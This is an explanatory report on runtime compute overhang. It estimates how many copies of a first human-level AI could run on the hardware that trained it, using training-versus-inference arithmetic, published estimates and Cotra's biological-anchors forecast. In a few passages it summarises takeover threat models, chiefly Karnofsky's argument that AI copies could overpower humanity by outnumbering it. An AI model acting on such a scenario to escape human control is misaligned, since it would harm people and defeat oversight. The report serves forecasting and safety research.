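# Runtime compute overhang and how many copies of the first human-level AI could run at once

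## What training and running an AI system cost in compute, and what an overhang is

A runtime compute overhang exists when the hardware to run many copies of a powerful AI system is already available when its developers finish the first one. The idea comes from AI forecasting, where researchers try to predict when AI will match human professionals at mental work (human-level AI, for short) and how quickly the world will change after that. If the first human-level system needs every computer its developers can get, they can run only one copy, and its arrival might matter about as much as hiring one very expensive employee. If it needs only a small fraction of the hardware they already own, they could have a large AI workforce within days. Which case is closer to the truth depends heavily on how much compute it takes to train an AI system compared with running it.

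### Training once, running many times

Most of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters. To train a language model, a neural network that predicts text, developers collect an enormous amount of text and split it into tokens, which average a little less than a word. At each token, the model predicts the next one, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct prediction more likely. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Running the model is called inference, and it generates new text from an input one token at a time.

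Training and running an AI system both consist of arithmetic, so the compute for both is measured using the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Training compute is a total, in FLOP, while runtime compute is a rate, in FLOP/s, because a running model occupies hardware for as long as it works.

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, makes the gap concrete. It has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on roughly 300 billion tokens. As a rule of thumb, passing one token through such a network takes about two FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about three times as much per token, because after each guess the program also has to work backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change. That gives:

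- training compute ≈ 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP
- running the finished model ≈ 2 × 175 billion ≈ 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token

Training GPT-3 took as many arithmetic operations as generating about 900 billion tokens with it. This ratio depends only on the number of training tokens, because the parameter count cancels when training compute is divided by compute per generated token. A smaller model trained on the same text would have the same ratio.

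A comparison based on cost gives a similar result. In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Jones (2020) used an estimate of $5 million for the computing behind GPT-3's training, or about 500 years of work for a single GPU, the type of processor that does most AI computation. To estimate the running cost, he took OpenAI's figure of 0.4 kilowatt-hours of electricity per 100 pages of output, guessed that hardware costs about five times as much as power, and arrived at 500 pages per dollar. At that rate, the training budget would have bought 2.5 billion pages, which at a few hundred tokens a page is again roughly a trillion tokens. The match is this close partly by luck, since Jones guessed the hardware cost, but the estimate is probably right to the nearest factor of ten. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the 3 kilowatts a car's air conditioner draws would keep GPT-3 writing some 700 pages an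 hour.

Chips differ a lot in speed, so forecasters usually count hardware in H100-equivalents, meaning the quantity of chips that has the computing power of one H100. The H100 is a data-centre processor that Nvidia released in 2022, and it can do roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use. At full rated speed, one H100 would take about ten years to train GPT-3, and a thousand would take under four days, though real training runs fall short of the rated speed.

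A running model needs memory as well as arithmetic. GPT-3's parameters fill about 350 gigabytes in the usual format, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy needs at least five chips, even though writing ten tokens a second would use well under one per cent of one chip's arithmetic capacity. Operators use more of that capacity by serving many requests at once from the same stored parameters. The 900-billion-token comparison also leaves open how many tokens a job takes. A model that writes out long reasoning before every answer may use hundreds of times as many tokens as one that answers straight away, and a good part of the later dispute is about this difference.

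### Hardware overhang and its opposite

The usual definition of an overhang comes from *Hardware overhang*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop. In an overhang, enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time anyone has written the software for them. If the owners of that hardware use it to run AI, there will probably be a great many powerful systems as soon as there is one. If the software instead arrives before the hardware to run it has become cheap, the first powerful systems will be very expensive and will stay rare until their price falls.

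Under this definition, the hardware has to exist and its owners have to be able to divert it to the new system. People tend to overlook the second condition. A billion idle phones would not count if the system needs large, fast, closely connected memory.

AI Impacts leaves open why the spare hardware would exist. One possibility is that the software comes late. Chips keep getting cheaper for decades while researchers fail to find the right program, so plenty of hardware is already available when they find it. Another is that training takes so much more compute than running that whoever trains the first system must already own enough hardware to run many copies. Early writers had late software in mind, while most people who worry about runtime overhang now have training compute in mind. The second explanation doesn't require late software, since a system that takes a lot of compute to train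 leaves spare hardware behind even if it arrives as early as the hardware allows.

### Software-limited and hardware-limited arrival

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) is a careful early treatment of the late-software version. It challenges an argument, popular among AI optimists such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, that human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. The argument's first premise is that exponential improvement in hardware will make processing power beyond that of the human brain cheap within several decades. The second is that the software for human-level AI will probably follow within two decades after that.

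Critics mostly attacked the second premise, arguing that people could have fast computers without knowing how to program a mind. Shulman and Sandberg asked what follows if the critics are right. Sandberg summarized their answer in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), which he posted the day after they gave the talk.

In the hardware-limited case, computing power is what holds AI back. Researchers will then build human-level AI as soon as the biggest available machine is barely powerful enough, leaving little computing power for more copies. Any intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems design better AI systems, has to wait for more hardware, so at first it goes no faster than Moore's law, the steady historical doubling in the power of chips.

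In the software-limited case, human-level AI is delayed by a missing insight, and hardware keeps improving long after it is good enough to run such a system. Whoever finds the insight can then run many copies at once, or a few very fast or very large ones. Sandberg called this a "hardware overhang" and thought it could allow a sharp intelligence explosion.

The result is a bit awkward for people who think the whole subject is overblown. People who expect human-level AI late because they are pessimistic about software should expect it to arrive abruptly, while optimists about software should expect it to arrive early and gradually. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a late and smooth arrival.

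Sandberg and Shulman looked for evidence on which case holds. Better hardware had clearly helped in chess, computer vision and text processing, but software advances often brought larger improvements. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved nearly as much. They suspected serial bottlenecks, because good algorithmic ideas are rare, experiments take time, and 10,000 people working for one year probably can't do what 1,000 people do in ten. If so, progress would be slow and fitful, and a breakthrough could catch most societies unprepared, give a strong advantage to whoever made it first, and leave little time to make the systems safe.

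That was a reasonable reading in 2010, and its reasoning about software-limited arrival still holds. The hardware-limited half assumes, though Sandberg's summary doesn't say so, that creating the first system takes about as much computing power as running it. That is close to true for a program written by hand but far from true for GPT-3, which took much more computing power to train than it takes to run. A developer with barely enough hardware to train a human-level network would still have far more than one copy needs. Many copies could therefore run at once even after an early, hardware-limited arrival.

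The idea reached a wider audience through Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*. Luke Muehlhauser then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Nick Bostrom directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They wrote that recursive self-improvement or what they called a "computing overhang" could make the transition from human to machine control sudden. In their late-software scenario, Moore's law continues while the algorithms for general intelligence prove very hard to find, so a great deal of cheap computing power is available when someone finds them. AI systems could then copy themselves, or be copied, onto existing machines until they outnumbered people, and each might think thousands or millions of times faster than a person. Muehlhauser and Bostrom did not estimate how much hardware a human-level system would need. The number of copies depends on that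 figure, so without it, AI systems outnumbering people is only a possibility.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also from 2014, put hardware inside a general account of speed. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, gives his basic equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Bostrom thought hardware could have low recalcitrance, because a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines. He also expected a human-level system to attract more money and talent, and later to work on improving itself. He therefore thought a rapid transition was likely, though he couldn't exclude a slow one. Readers in the group objected that a project would have used up cheap, helpful hardware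 long before it reached human level, and later writers have developed this into a serious argument.

### Two other things people call an overhang

By the time GPT-3 appeared, "overhang" had picked up other meanings, most clearly in Jones's essay. Jones meant that people had been able to build transformative AI for some time but hadn't, because nobody had realised it was possible. The surplus was money. GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in computing and perhaps $10 million in labour, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft together were spending something like $100 billion a year on research and capital projects. A company could therefore put $1 billion or more into a model a hundred times larger as soon as its executives took language models seriously. Jones worried somewhat about networking hundreds of thousands of chips together. He also noted that GPT-3's chips came to only about 1% of Nvidia's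 data-centre sales for one quarter, so several hundredfold scale-ups at once could exhaust the supply.

He also estimated that a model a thousand times larger than GPT-3 would cost about $2 a page to run, compared with a fifth of a cent for GPT-3. He considered that still very cheap. But unspent training money and spare running capacity are different quantities, because spending the money on a bigger model makes each copy more expensive to run.

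This training-budget sense has become common. In *Taboo "compute overhang"*, Stein-Perlman (2023) asked friends what the term meant and got several different answers. The most popular was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He thought that definition useless because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, so "enough" is meaningful only for a stated level of algorithms. If the field had to settle on one meaning, he preferred how far developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. AI Impacts uses much the same sense in *Cruxes for overhang*, which discusses whether restrictions on training would lead to a sudden catch-up once they ended.

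Another kind of overhang is old hardware that better algorithms could put to use. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), by an author who posts as hippke, tried to measure this in chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. The author wanted to know how small a computer could have done it with modern software. He or she simulated 10,000 matches in which Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, played slowed-down versions of itself and a series of older programs, varying how many positions it could examine per game. The author then used old benchmarks to convert those limits into the speeds of historical machines.

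When limited to 68 million instructions per second, Stockfish played at Kasparov's level, an Elo rating of about 2,850. An Intel 486 running at 100 MHz, a desktop processor introduced in 1994, manages about 70 million. A 1994 desktop computer therefore had enough processing power to play at the champion's level three years before a supercomputer did, but it lacked the program. At its widest, the gap was a little over ten years of hardware progress, or two to three orders of magnitude in compute. The author put the error in the compute estimates at perhaps 20%, which is small compared with that gap.

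This is convincing as a measurement of chess, although the tests kept memory constant, which may make the oldest machines look better than they were. The further claim that future AI algorithms will likely get two to three orders of magnitude more out of today's hardware is a guess based on one game. The same experiment contains a hint against it, because Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network program, handled slow machines worse than Stockfish did, and the author noted that some old computers could not run large networks at all. Newer kinds of AI may need newer kinds of chips, which would reduce the amount of old hardware they could use.

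The chess result bears on runtime overhang because better algorithms can reduce the compute each copy needs. But it shows a gap between past and present software, which would exist even if training took no compute. hippke distinguishes the two ideas in a short aside, which describes the modern form of runtime overhang: an overhang becomes relevant if AI takes a lot of compute to build and less to run, as current neural networks do.

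### Takeoff

Whether an overhang makes takeoff abrupt depends on how takeoff is defined. In this report, takeoff is the transition from AI that does a modest share of human cognitive work to AI that can do all of it, and it is fast if it takes months or a few years. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's takeoff starts later, at human level, and ends at superintelligence. He calls it slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast only if it takes minutes to days. A fast takeoff by this report's definition could therefore be a moderate one by Bostrom's. A commenter under Stein-Perlman's post traced the earlier starting point to the researcher Paul Christiano, in whose view takeoff begins before human-level AI exists.

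Tom Davidson, who has built a detailed model of takeoff, distinguishes growth in AI's capability from growth in its impact. Capability is what the best systems could do. Impact is what they actually change in the economy and the world, and it can lag well behind capability if firms are slow to adopt the systems or there is too little hardware. A runtime overhang affects impact first, because ten thousand copies of a model can do ten thousand jobs even though they are no cleverer than one copy. It affects capability only indirectly, if the copies do AI research and that research succeeds.

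## The argument that the hardware used for training can run a large population of copies

Ten thousand copies can do ten thousand jobs only if somebody has the hardware to run them. The usual reason for expecting that somebody will is that the chips that trained the model are still there when training ends. The developer can switch them to running the finished model, and the number of copies they can run is their speed divided by the speed that one copy needs:

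copies = (training compute ÷ training time) ÷ runtime compute per copy

Training compute divided by training time gives the average rate, in FLOP/s, at which the training cluster (a large group of connected chips working on one job) did useful arithmetic. The formula assumes that the chips fall short of their rated speed by about as much when running the model as when training it.

Training GPT-3 took as much arithmetic as generating about 900 billion tokens. If OpenAI had spread that training over 10 million seconds, or about four months, the same chips could afterwards have generated 90,000 tokens a second, enough to run 9,000 copies at ten tokens a second each. GPT-3 couldn't do a professional's job, so these copies would not have been equivalent to 9,000 workers, but the same calculation applies to a system that could do such a job.

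### Working out the count from training compute

Nobody knows how many parameters the first human-level system will have, so forecasters infer the number from its training compute, using a result that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022. They found that, for a fixed amount of training compute, a language model performs best when trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Forecasters call this Chinchilla scaling, after the model DeepMind trained to demonstrate it. If a developer follows this rule, the model's size determines both its training compute and the compute needed to run each copy.

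The calculation needs four quantities:

- p is the number of parameters.
- m is the number of training tokens per parameter, here 20.
- k is the number of FLOP per parameter in a forward pass, which is one run of the network and produces one token. The rule of thumb for GPT-3 was two. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report, a long forecast of AI timelines that compares AI systems with brains, uses 1.5.
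- h is a horizon factor, here 1.5. Some training makes the model carry out a long task before anyone can tell whether it did well. That adds to training compute but doesn't make the finished model any more expensive to run.

A forward pass takes k·p FLOP. Training processes m·p tokens at about three forward passes each, as it did for GPT-3. Training compute is therefore:

training compute = 3 · h · k · m · p²

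The number of parameters appears squared because a larger model costs more per token and also needs more tokens. Davidson used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP as the training compute of GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023. With that figure and a four-month training run, the steps are:

- 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 20 = 135, so p² = 3 × 10²⁵ ÷ 135 and p is about 470 billion
- each forward pass takes 1.5 × 470 billion ≈ 7 × 10¹¹ FLOP
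- the cluster works at 3 × 10²⁵ ÷ 10⁷ = 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s
- the cluster can therefore generate about 4.2 million tokens a second
- at ten tokens a second each, it can work on about 420,000 tasks in parallel

Davidson published a version of this estimate with rounder numbers in 2023, in a footnote to *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, a Planned Obsolescence blog post about how quickly AI might go from matching human experts to far surpassing them. He assumed that a forward pass takes about 10¹² FLOP and got 300,000 tasks. The formula gives the same answer with two FLOP per parameter and no horizon factor. The gap between 300,000 and 420,000 is well within the uncertainty about GPT-4's training compute, which OpenAI hasn't published.

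A "copy" in this arithmetic is a stream of work that shares a set of parameters with other copies. The copies have to share because, as Davidson acknowledged, OpenAI wouldn't have enough memory for 300,000 separate sets. Working at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s takes roughly 3,000 H100s at full rated speed, and together they have 240 terabytes of memory. One set of 470 billion parameters fills a little under one terabyte, so the cluster could hold at most about 250 sets, each serving some 1,700 tasks.

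Each task also needs memory for the text the model has read so far. If 420,000 tasks shared 240 terabytes, each would have less than 600 megabytes, even if the parameters took up no room. Chips in real clusters run below their rated speed, so these clusters need more chips and therefore have more memory. But when tasks involve keeping track of long documents, a cluster could easily run out of memory before it uses all its computing power.

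### A hundred times the compute, ten times the copies

Because the cost of a forward pass appears in both training compute and runtime compute, part of it cancels, and the formula simplifies to:

copies = 3 · h · m · p ÷ (training time × tokens per second per copy)

The number of copies is therefore proportional to the number of parameters, which grows with the square root of training compute. A model with ten times as many parameters needs ten times as many training tokens, and each token takes ten times as much compute, so training takes a hundred times as much compute. To finish in the same four months, the developer needs a cluster a hundred times as fast. Each copy of the larger model needs ten times as much compute to run, so the faster cluster can run ten times as many copies.

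| Training compute | Parameters | H100s needed at full rated speed | Copies at 10 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 470 billion | 3,000 | 420,000 |
| 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 4.7 trillion | 300,000 | 4.2 million |
| 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 47 trillion | 30 million | 42 million |
| 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 4,700 trillion | 300 billion | 4.2 billion |

Larger training runs allow more copies in total but fewer per chip. Each H100 runs about 140 copies in the first row and between one and two in the third. The last row would take more than 30 H100s for every person alive, so it only illustrates what the formula implies. If human-level AI turned out to need that much compute, better chips or better methods would have to supply most of it.

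The square-root relationship depends on developers splitting extra compute evenly between a bigger model and more training text. If they put all of it into a bigger model and reused the same text, the compute needed for training and for running the model would grow in proportion, and the number of copies wouldn't change. If they kept the model the same size and trained it on a hundred times as much text, they could run a hundred times as many copies. So the size of the overhang depends heavily on what developers do when they run short of new text.

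The number of copies also depends on training time. A developer that wants to train the same model in one month instead of four needs a cluster four times as fast, which can then run four times as many copies.

### The published estimates

Davidson's 2023 post extends the estimate from GPT-4 to larger models, assuming that GPT-5 would have ten times GPT-4's parameters and ten times its data, and that GPT-6 would have ten times as much of each again. On these assumptions, OpenAI could run GPT-5 on millions of tasks at once and GPT-6 on tens of millions. The models that OpenAI later released under those names need not match these assumptions.

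He then imagined that GPT-6 was as good at AI research as the average OpenAI researcher. OpenAI's research staff would in effect grow from hundreds of people to tens of millions, about a 100,000-fold increase, which Davidson compared to going from 1,000 people to the entire US workforce. The 100,000-fold figure is the post's best known, and the opening lines apply it to any lab whose AI can fully replace its employees. But it depends on a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's and a starting staff of about 300. If a model of GPT-4's size had been good enough to replace those researchers, the same method would have given about a 1,000-fold increase.

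In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Davidson gave a toy example in which the chips that trained the first AI able to do all of a lab's research could run 40 million forward passes a second. He compared that with the hundreds of people then advancing the best systems at AI labs. The formula gives almost the same rate for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is enough for about 4 million workers at ten passes a second each.

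*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gave a similar estimate: a frontier training cluster could run "probably hundreds of thousands" of copies, each writing about ten words a second. It expected the number to reach many millions within a few years if developers use efficiency gains to run more copies rather than faster ones. For comparison, perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do some kind of research on AI software, but the vast majority don't work on the most advanced systems.

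Forethought also estimated that the compute needed to run a language model of a given quality halves about every six months. This is the midpoint between an estimate of about eight months, which covers only training, and one of about four months, which is based on prices and so also reflects cheaper hardware. If that rate held, two years after training a model, the same cluster could run 16 times as many copies of an equally good one.

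*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a 2024 forum post by the pseudonymous author devrandom, estimates the number of copies from hardware and measured speeds instead of a scaling rule. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on a cluster of about 24,000 H100s. devrandom took the speed of one H100 running that model to be 2,000 tokens a second and allowed each copy 40 tokens a second. At those rates, each chip could run 50 copies and the cluster could run 1.2 million. The post originally gave 1.6 million because devrandom had divided by 30 instead of 40, an error that a commenter noticed.

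The rate of 2,000 tokens a second amounts to about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, more than a quarter of the H100's rated speed. This is a useful check on the theory because it means a running model can use a sizable share of a chip's arithmetic capacity when it serves many tasks at once.

The estimate of 1.2 million copies is generous because the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 is small for the cluster. Training it on about 15 trillion tokens, over 200 per parameter, took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A cluster of 24,000 H100s could do that in about three days at rated speed, and probably in a week or two in practice. At the time, Meta was also training a 400-billion-parameter model, which needs nearly six times as much arithmetic per token, so the same chips would run only about 200,000 copies of it. A developer's best system will usually be the one that kept its cluster busy for months, so its copy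 count is the more relevant one.

devrandom assumed that the ratio between training and running would be the same for a human-level model, and defended this with a comparison to childhood. Over 20 years, a person takes in perhaps 10 million bits of raw visual data a second, or about 6 × 10¹⁵ bits in all. Llama 3's training text comes to about 2 × 10¹⁴ bits. devrandom called these amounts comparable, although the child's is some 25 times larger and most of it is probably repetitive. The comparison bears on the count because the number of copies rises with the amount of training data. If human-level AI could learn from very little data, its training cluster could be small, and devrandom listed this as one way the overhang could shrink.

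In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei repeated a definition of powerful AI from his earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under this definition, developers can repurpose the resources that trained the model to run millions of instances, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He said that this matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027, but he didn't show the calculation. Because he runs Anthropic, he presumably knows more than most people about how large its clusters are. For a thought experiment about national security, he instead used a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. The essay doesn't derive that number from compute, and it looks like a round figure chosen to make the scale vivid.

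The largest estimate comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he argued that AI systems no smarter than people could still overpower humanity by outnumbering it. He took his inputs from Cotra's report and assumed that training would take 10³⁰ FLOP and that running one human-level copy would take 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At that rate, the training compute would run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same amount of compute again to run several hundred million copies for a year each.

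Karnofsky wrote that this population would be more than a thousand times the size of Intel's or Google's staff, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. He chose inputs suited to an early arrival, around 2036. His running cost is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and his training cost is ten times her central estimate of what developers will be able to afford in that year. Cotra's central assumptions would have given more copies at a later date. Karnofsky also said that the single giant training run in Cotra's report is a simplification for setting bounds, and he used it only to make the example concrete.

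| Estimate | Hardware | One copy | Number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned Obsolescence, GPT-4 | Trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in four months | 10 tokens a second | 300,000 |
| Planned Obsolescence, imagined GPT-6 | Trained with 10,000 times as much compute | 10 tokens a second | Tens of millions |
| Davidson's talk | Chips that trained the first full automator of AI research | 10 forward passes a second | 4 million |
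| Forethought | A frontier training cluster of 2025 | About 10 words a second | Hundreds of thousands |
| devrandom | 24,000 H100s | 40 tokens a second | 1.2 million |
| Amodei | A training cluster of about 2027 | 10 to 100 times human speed | Millions |
| Cold Takes | Trained with 10³⁰ FLOP | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a year | About 300 million |

### Why the estimates differ by a factor of a thousand

Most of the gap between 300,000 and 300 million comes from the size of the training run. Karnofsky's 10³⁰ FLOP is about 33,000 times the estimate for GPT-4. The formula that gave 420,000 copies for GPT-4 scales with the square root of training compute, so it gives about 180 times as many for Karnofsky's system, or about 77 million.

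The rest of the difference comes from how much computation each estimate assumes per worker. Under Chinchilla scaling, a model trained with 10³⁰ FLOP would have about 86 trillion parameters, and running it at ten tokens a second would take 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Karnofsky assumed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is 13 times less. That raises the count from 77 million to about a billion copies running for four months, the same amount of work as his 300 million running for a year. His assumptions fit the formula only if human-level AI can do its work at about one token a second, or with a much smaller model than the formula predicts from its training compute. Both are possible, but he estimated training and runtime compute separately, by comparing AI with the brain, and didn't derive one from the other.

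Speed explains some of the other differences between the estimates. devrandom's copies run at 40 tokens a second and Davidson's at ten, so devrandom's 1.2 million copies would be nearly 5 million at Davidson's speed. Amodei's "millions" of copies are at least ten times as fast as people, so they would do the work of tens or even hundreds of millions of people, which is much closer to Karnofsky's estimate.

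Davidson treated copies and speed as interchangeable. Instead of 10 million AIs thinking at human speed, OpenAI could have 1 million thinking ten times faster, or 100,000 thinking a hundred times faster. In practice this trade is limited, because an H100 reaches 2,000 tokens a second on Llama 3 by working on many tasks at once and can't give all of that speed to one of them. devrandom mentioned a specialised processor, the GroqChip, that runs a single instance of a 70-billion-parameter model at 300 tokens a second, 30 times Davidson's figure for human speed. A developer with ordinary chips would have to accept slower copies or buy different hardware.

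Each copy can also run continuously, for 8,760 hours a year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000. In hours worked, 420,000 copies are therefore equivalent to about 1.8 million full-time employees.

All of this assumes that a system producing ten tokens a second does the work of one person. The assumption comes from Davidson's definition of expert-human-level AI as a system in which each forward pass is as useful as a tenth of a second of a human expert's thought. He excluded systems that reach expert quality by having many weaker AIs work together and think for much longer than a person would. Any system that meets this definition needs ten forward passes a second to match one worker, but the first system able to do the job may not meet it.

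Davidson raised this problem himself at Anthropic. The first AI able to automate AI research might have to think step by step for a thousand forward passes to match one second of human work. His 40 million passes a second would then match the work of 40,000 people rather than 4 million. He replied that research labour would still increase dramatically even after a thousandfold reduction, and that systems will at some point match an expert's second of thought in a few passes. That seems right, but it means the argument might not hold for the first system that can do the work.

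Forethought made the same concession with less favorable numbers. If the first such systems think for thousands of seconds to produce what an expert produces in one second, then 10 million of them would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Forethought expected more efficient software to reduce the compute required soon afterwards.

### When the training budget is already spent

The formula also assumes that the developer can still use its chips after training. A reader asked Karnofsky about this. A company that owns its supercomputer can run copies on it, but a company that rents its chips may have spent all its money on the training run. Another reader imagined a developer that spends 99% of its budget on training and can afford only 1% as much compute to run the trained model.

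Karnofsky accepted that the first transformative model might use up all its developer's resources. He explained that his argument requires someone to have twice the compute that training takes. He expected this because investors who had paid for the training run when it was speculative would probably pay at least as much again once it had worked. Even if they didn't, computing keeps getting cheaper, so someone else could soon afford both to train the model and to run it.

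The first reason is strong if the copies can do professional work. Suppose four more months on the cluster cost $1 billion, which is an invented price but not a low one for a cluster that trained a GPT-4-sized model. Spread over 420,000 copies, that is about $2,400 each, far less than a professional earns in four months. A lender could expect a profit from that without making any exotic assumptions. The developer could also start with very little compute. On Karnofsky's figures, 1% of the training compute would run about 3 million copies for a year, though for a GPT-4-sized system it would run only about 4,000 copies for the length of the training run.

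However, developers can raise money faster than they can get chips. A developer that rents its hardware has to outbid other customers to keep it, and one that owns its cluster may want it for training the next model.

The copies would also need more compute if they kept learning instead of running with fixed parameters. One of Karnofsky's readers pointed out that a system that had to improve itself continually might need a large fraction of its training compute all the time, in which case far fewer copies could run than the formula gives.

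A commenter on devrandom's post described an arrangement that would take less compute. The copies would do their ordinary work and, once every tens of thousands of forward passes, send a few kilobytes of new or difficult material to a central group of a few thousand chips. Those chips would train on it continually and send back small updates, so that no copy was more than a few hours out of date. On a cluster of 24,000 H100s, using 3,000 for this training would reduce the number of copies by about an eighth. This is a sketch, and nobody has shown that a model could learn a new profession this way. The proposal relies on the fact that training a model on a day's new experience takes far less compute than retraining it from scratch on everything.

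## The argument that a low compute requirement makes AI arrive early and abruptly

The number of copies that could run at once doesn't determine when a large AI workforce might appear or how much warning people would get, because someone has to train a human-level system first. Forecasters have mostly worked out the date from compute. They estimate how much compute it would take to train human-level AI, then project when a developer will be able to afford that much. A low training requirement therefore implies an early date. Davidson argued in detail that it also makes takeoff fast, for reasons that have little to do with the number of copies.

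### Cotra's forecast from the brain

Most of this work builds on *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), usually called Bio Anchors, which Cotra wrote at Open Philanthropy. She tried to predict when developers could afford to train a "transformative model" (TAI stands for transformative AI). According to a guide to the report by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, a transformative model is a single model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did if many copies of it were running.

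In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an AXRP podcast interview, Cotra also described her proxy as the cost of training one model that would bring about the transition if people deployed many copies of it everywhere. A single copy needn't do anything extraordinary. Her definition therefore assumes that many copies can run, and her forecast gives the date of a training run without a separate step for finding the hardware to run the model.

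Her numbers make that a reasonable thing to take for granted. Cotra first estimated the cost of running the model and then worked out the cost of training it. Her central estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and she guessed that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would need ten times as much, about 10¹⁶ FLOP for every subjective second. (A subjective second is the time in which the model takes in as much data as a person does in one second.) Judging by existing networks, she assumed one parameter for about every 30 of those FLOP, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than a brain has synapses. Training compute is then:

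training compute = F × H × K·P^α

- F is the runtime compute, about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second.
- H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, which is roughly how much experience it takes to find out whether a change to the model made it better or worse.
- K·P^α is the number of such stretches of experience that training needs. It rises with the number of parameters, P, and Cotra estimated K and α from theory and from experiments on existing networks.

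A model that answers customer-service calls could get useful feedback within a few minutes, and probably much sooner, since the customer's last remark is often enough to determine a good reply. Natural selection took years to test whether a change to the brain helped. Cotra thought H could plausibly be anywhere from one second to several years for a transformative model, and she called it her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median requirement runs from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on H.

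Dividing training compute by runtime compute cancels F and leaves the total amount of experience in training. With a requirement of 10³² FLOP, the ratio is the same as Karnofsky's. The overhang is large whenever a model needs far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime, however much compute it takes to run.

Cotra used this formula for short, medium and long horizons, and she added three other comparisons with biology. Epoch AI gives these medians, all for 2020 methods:

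| Anchor | What it compares training with | Median requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computing a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback every 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds | 10³² FLOP |
| Genome | A brain's computing power, with one parameter for each byte of the human genome | 10³³ FLOP |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback every 1,000 to 1 million subjective seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
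| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback every 1 million to 1 billion subjective seconds | 10³⁷ FLOP |
| Evolution | All the computing nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ FLOP |

She gave the three neural network anchors a combined weight of 65%, the genome and evolution anchors 10% each, and the lifetime anchor 5%, leaving 10% for the possibility that every anchor is too low. The lifetime anchor's compute estimate seemed too low to her, partly because it implied a substantial chance that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, had already used enough compute. The evolution anchor's estimate is rough, since it assumes that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode worm and that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time.

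The requirement then falls as researchers find better algorithms, while the largest affordable training run grows. Cotra assumed that the requirement halves every two to three years, the price of compute halves about every 2.5 years, and spending on the largest run doubles every two years from 2025. At these rates, the gap between the requirement and the largest affordable run shrinks by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Making the requirement ten times larger or smaller therefore moves the date by about two and a half years, until prices level off or spending reaches her ceiling of 1% of the largest country's GDP. She estimated an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

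### Why easier AI might mean faster takeoff

Bio Anchors gives a date for a single threshold, so it doesn't show whether AI would approach that threshold gradually or abruptly. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, added an earlier threshold and estimated the time between the two. At the first, AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and at the second it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms could do it profitably within a year if they made it a priority. Automating 20% of cognitive work would be worth about $10 trillion a year, since world output is about $100 trillion and roughly half of it pays for labour.

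Davidson measures progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If algorithms get ten times better between 2020 and 2025, a FLOP spent in 2025 counts as ten FLOPs spent in 2020. The length of takeoff is roughly a distance divided by a speed. The distance, which Davidson calls the effective FLOP gap, is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. The speed is how fast the effective compute in the largest training run grows.

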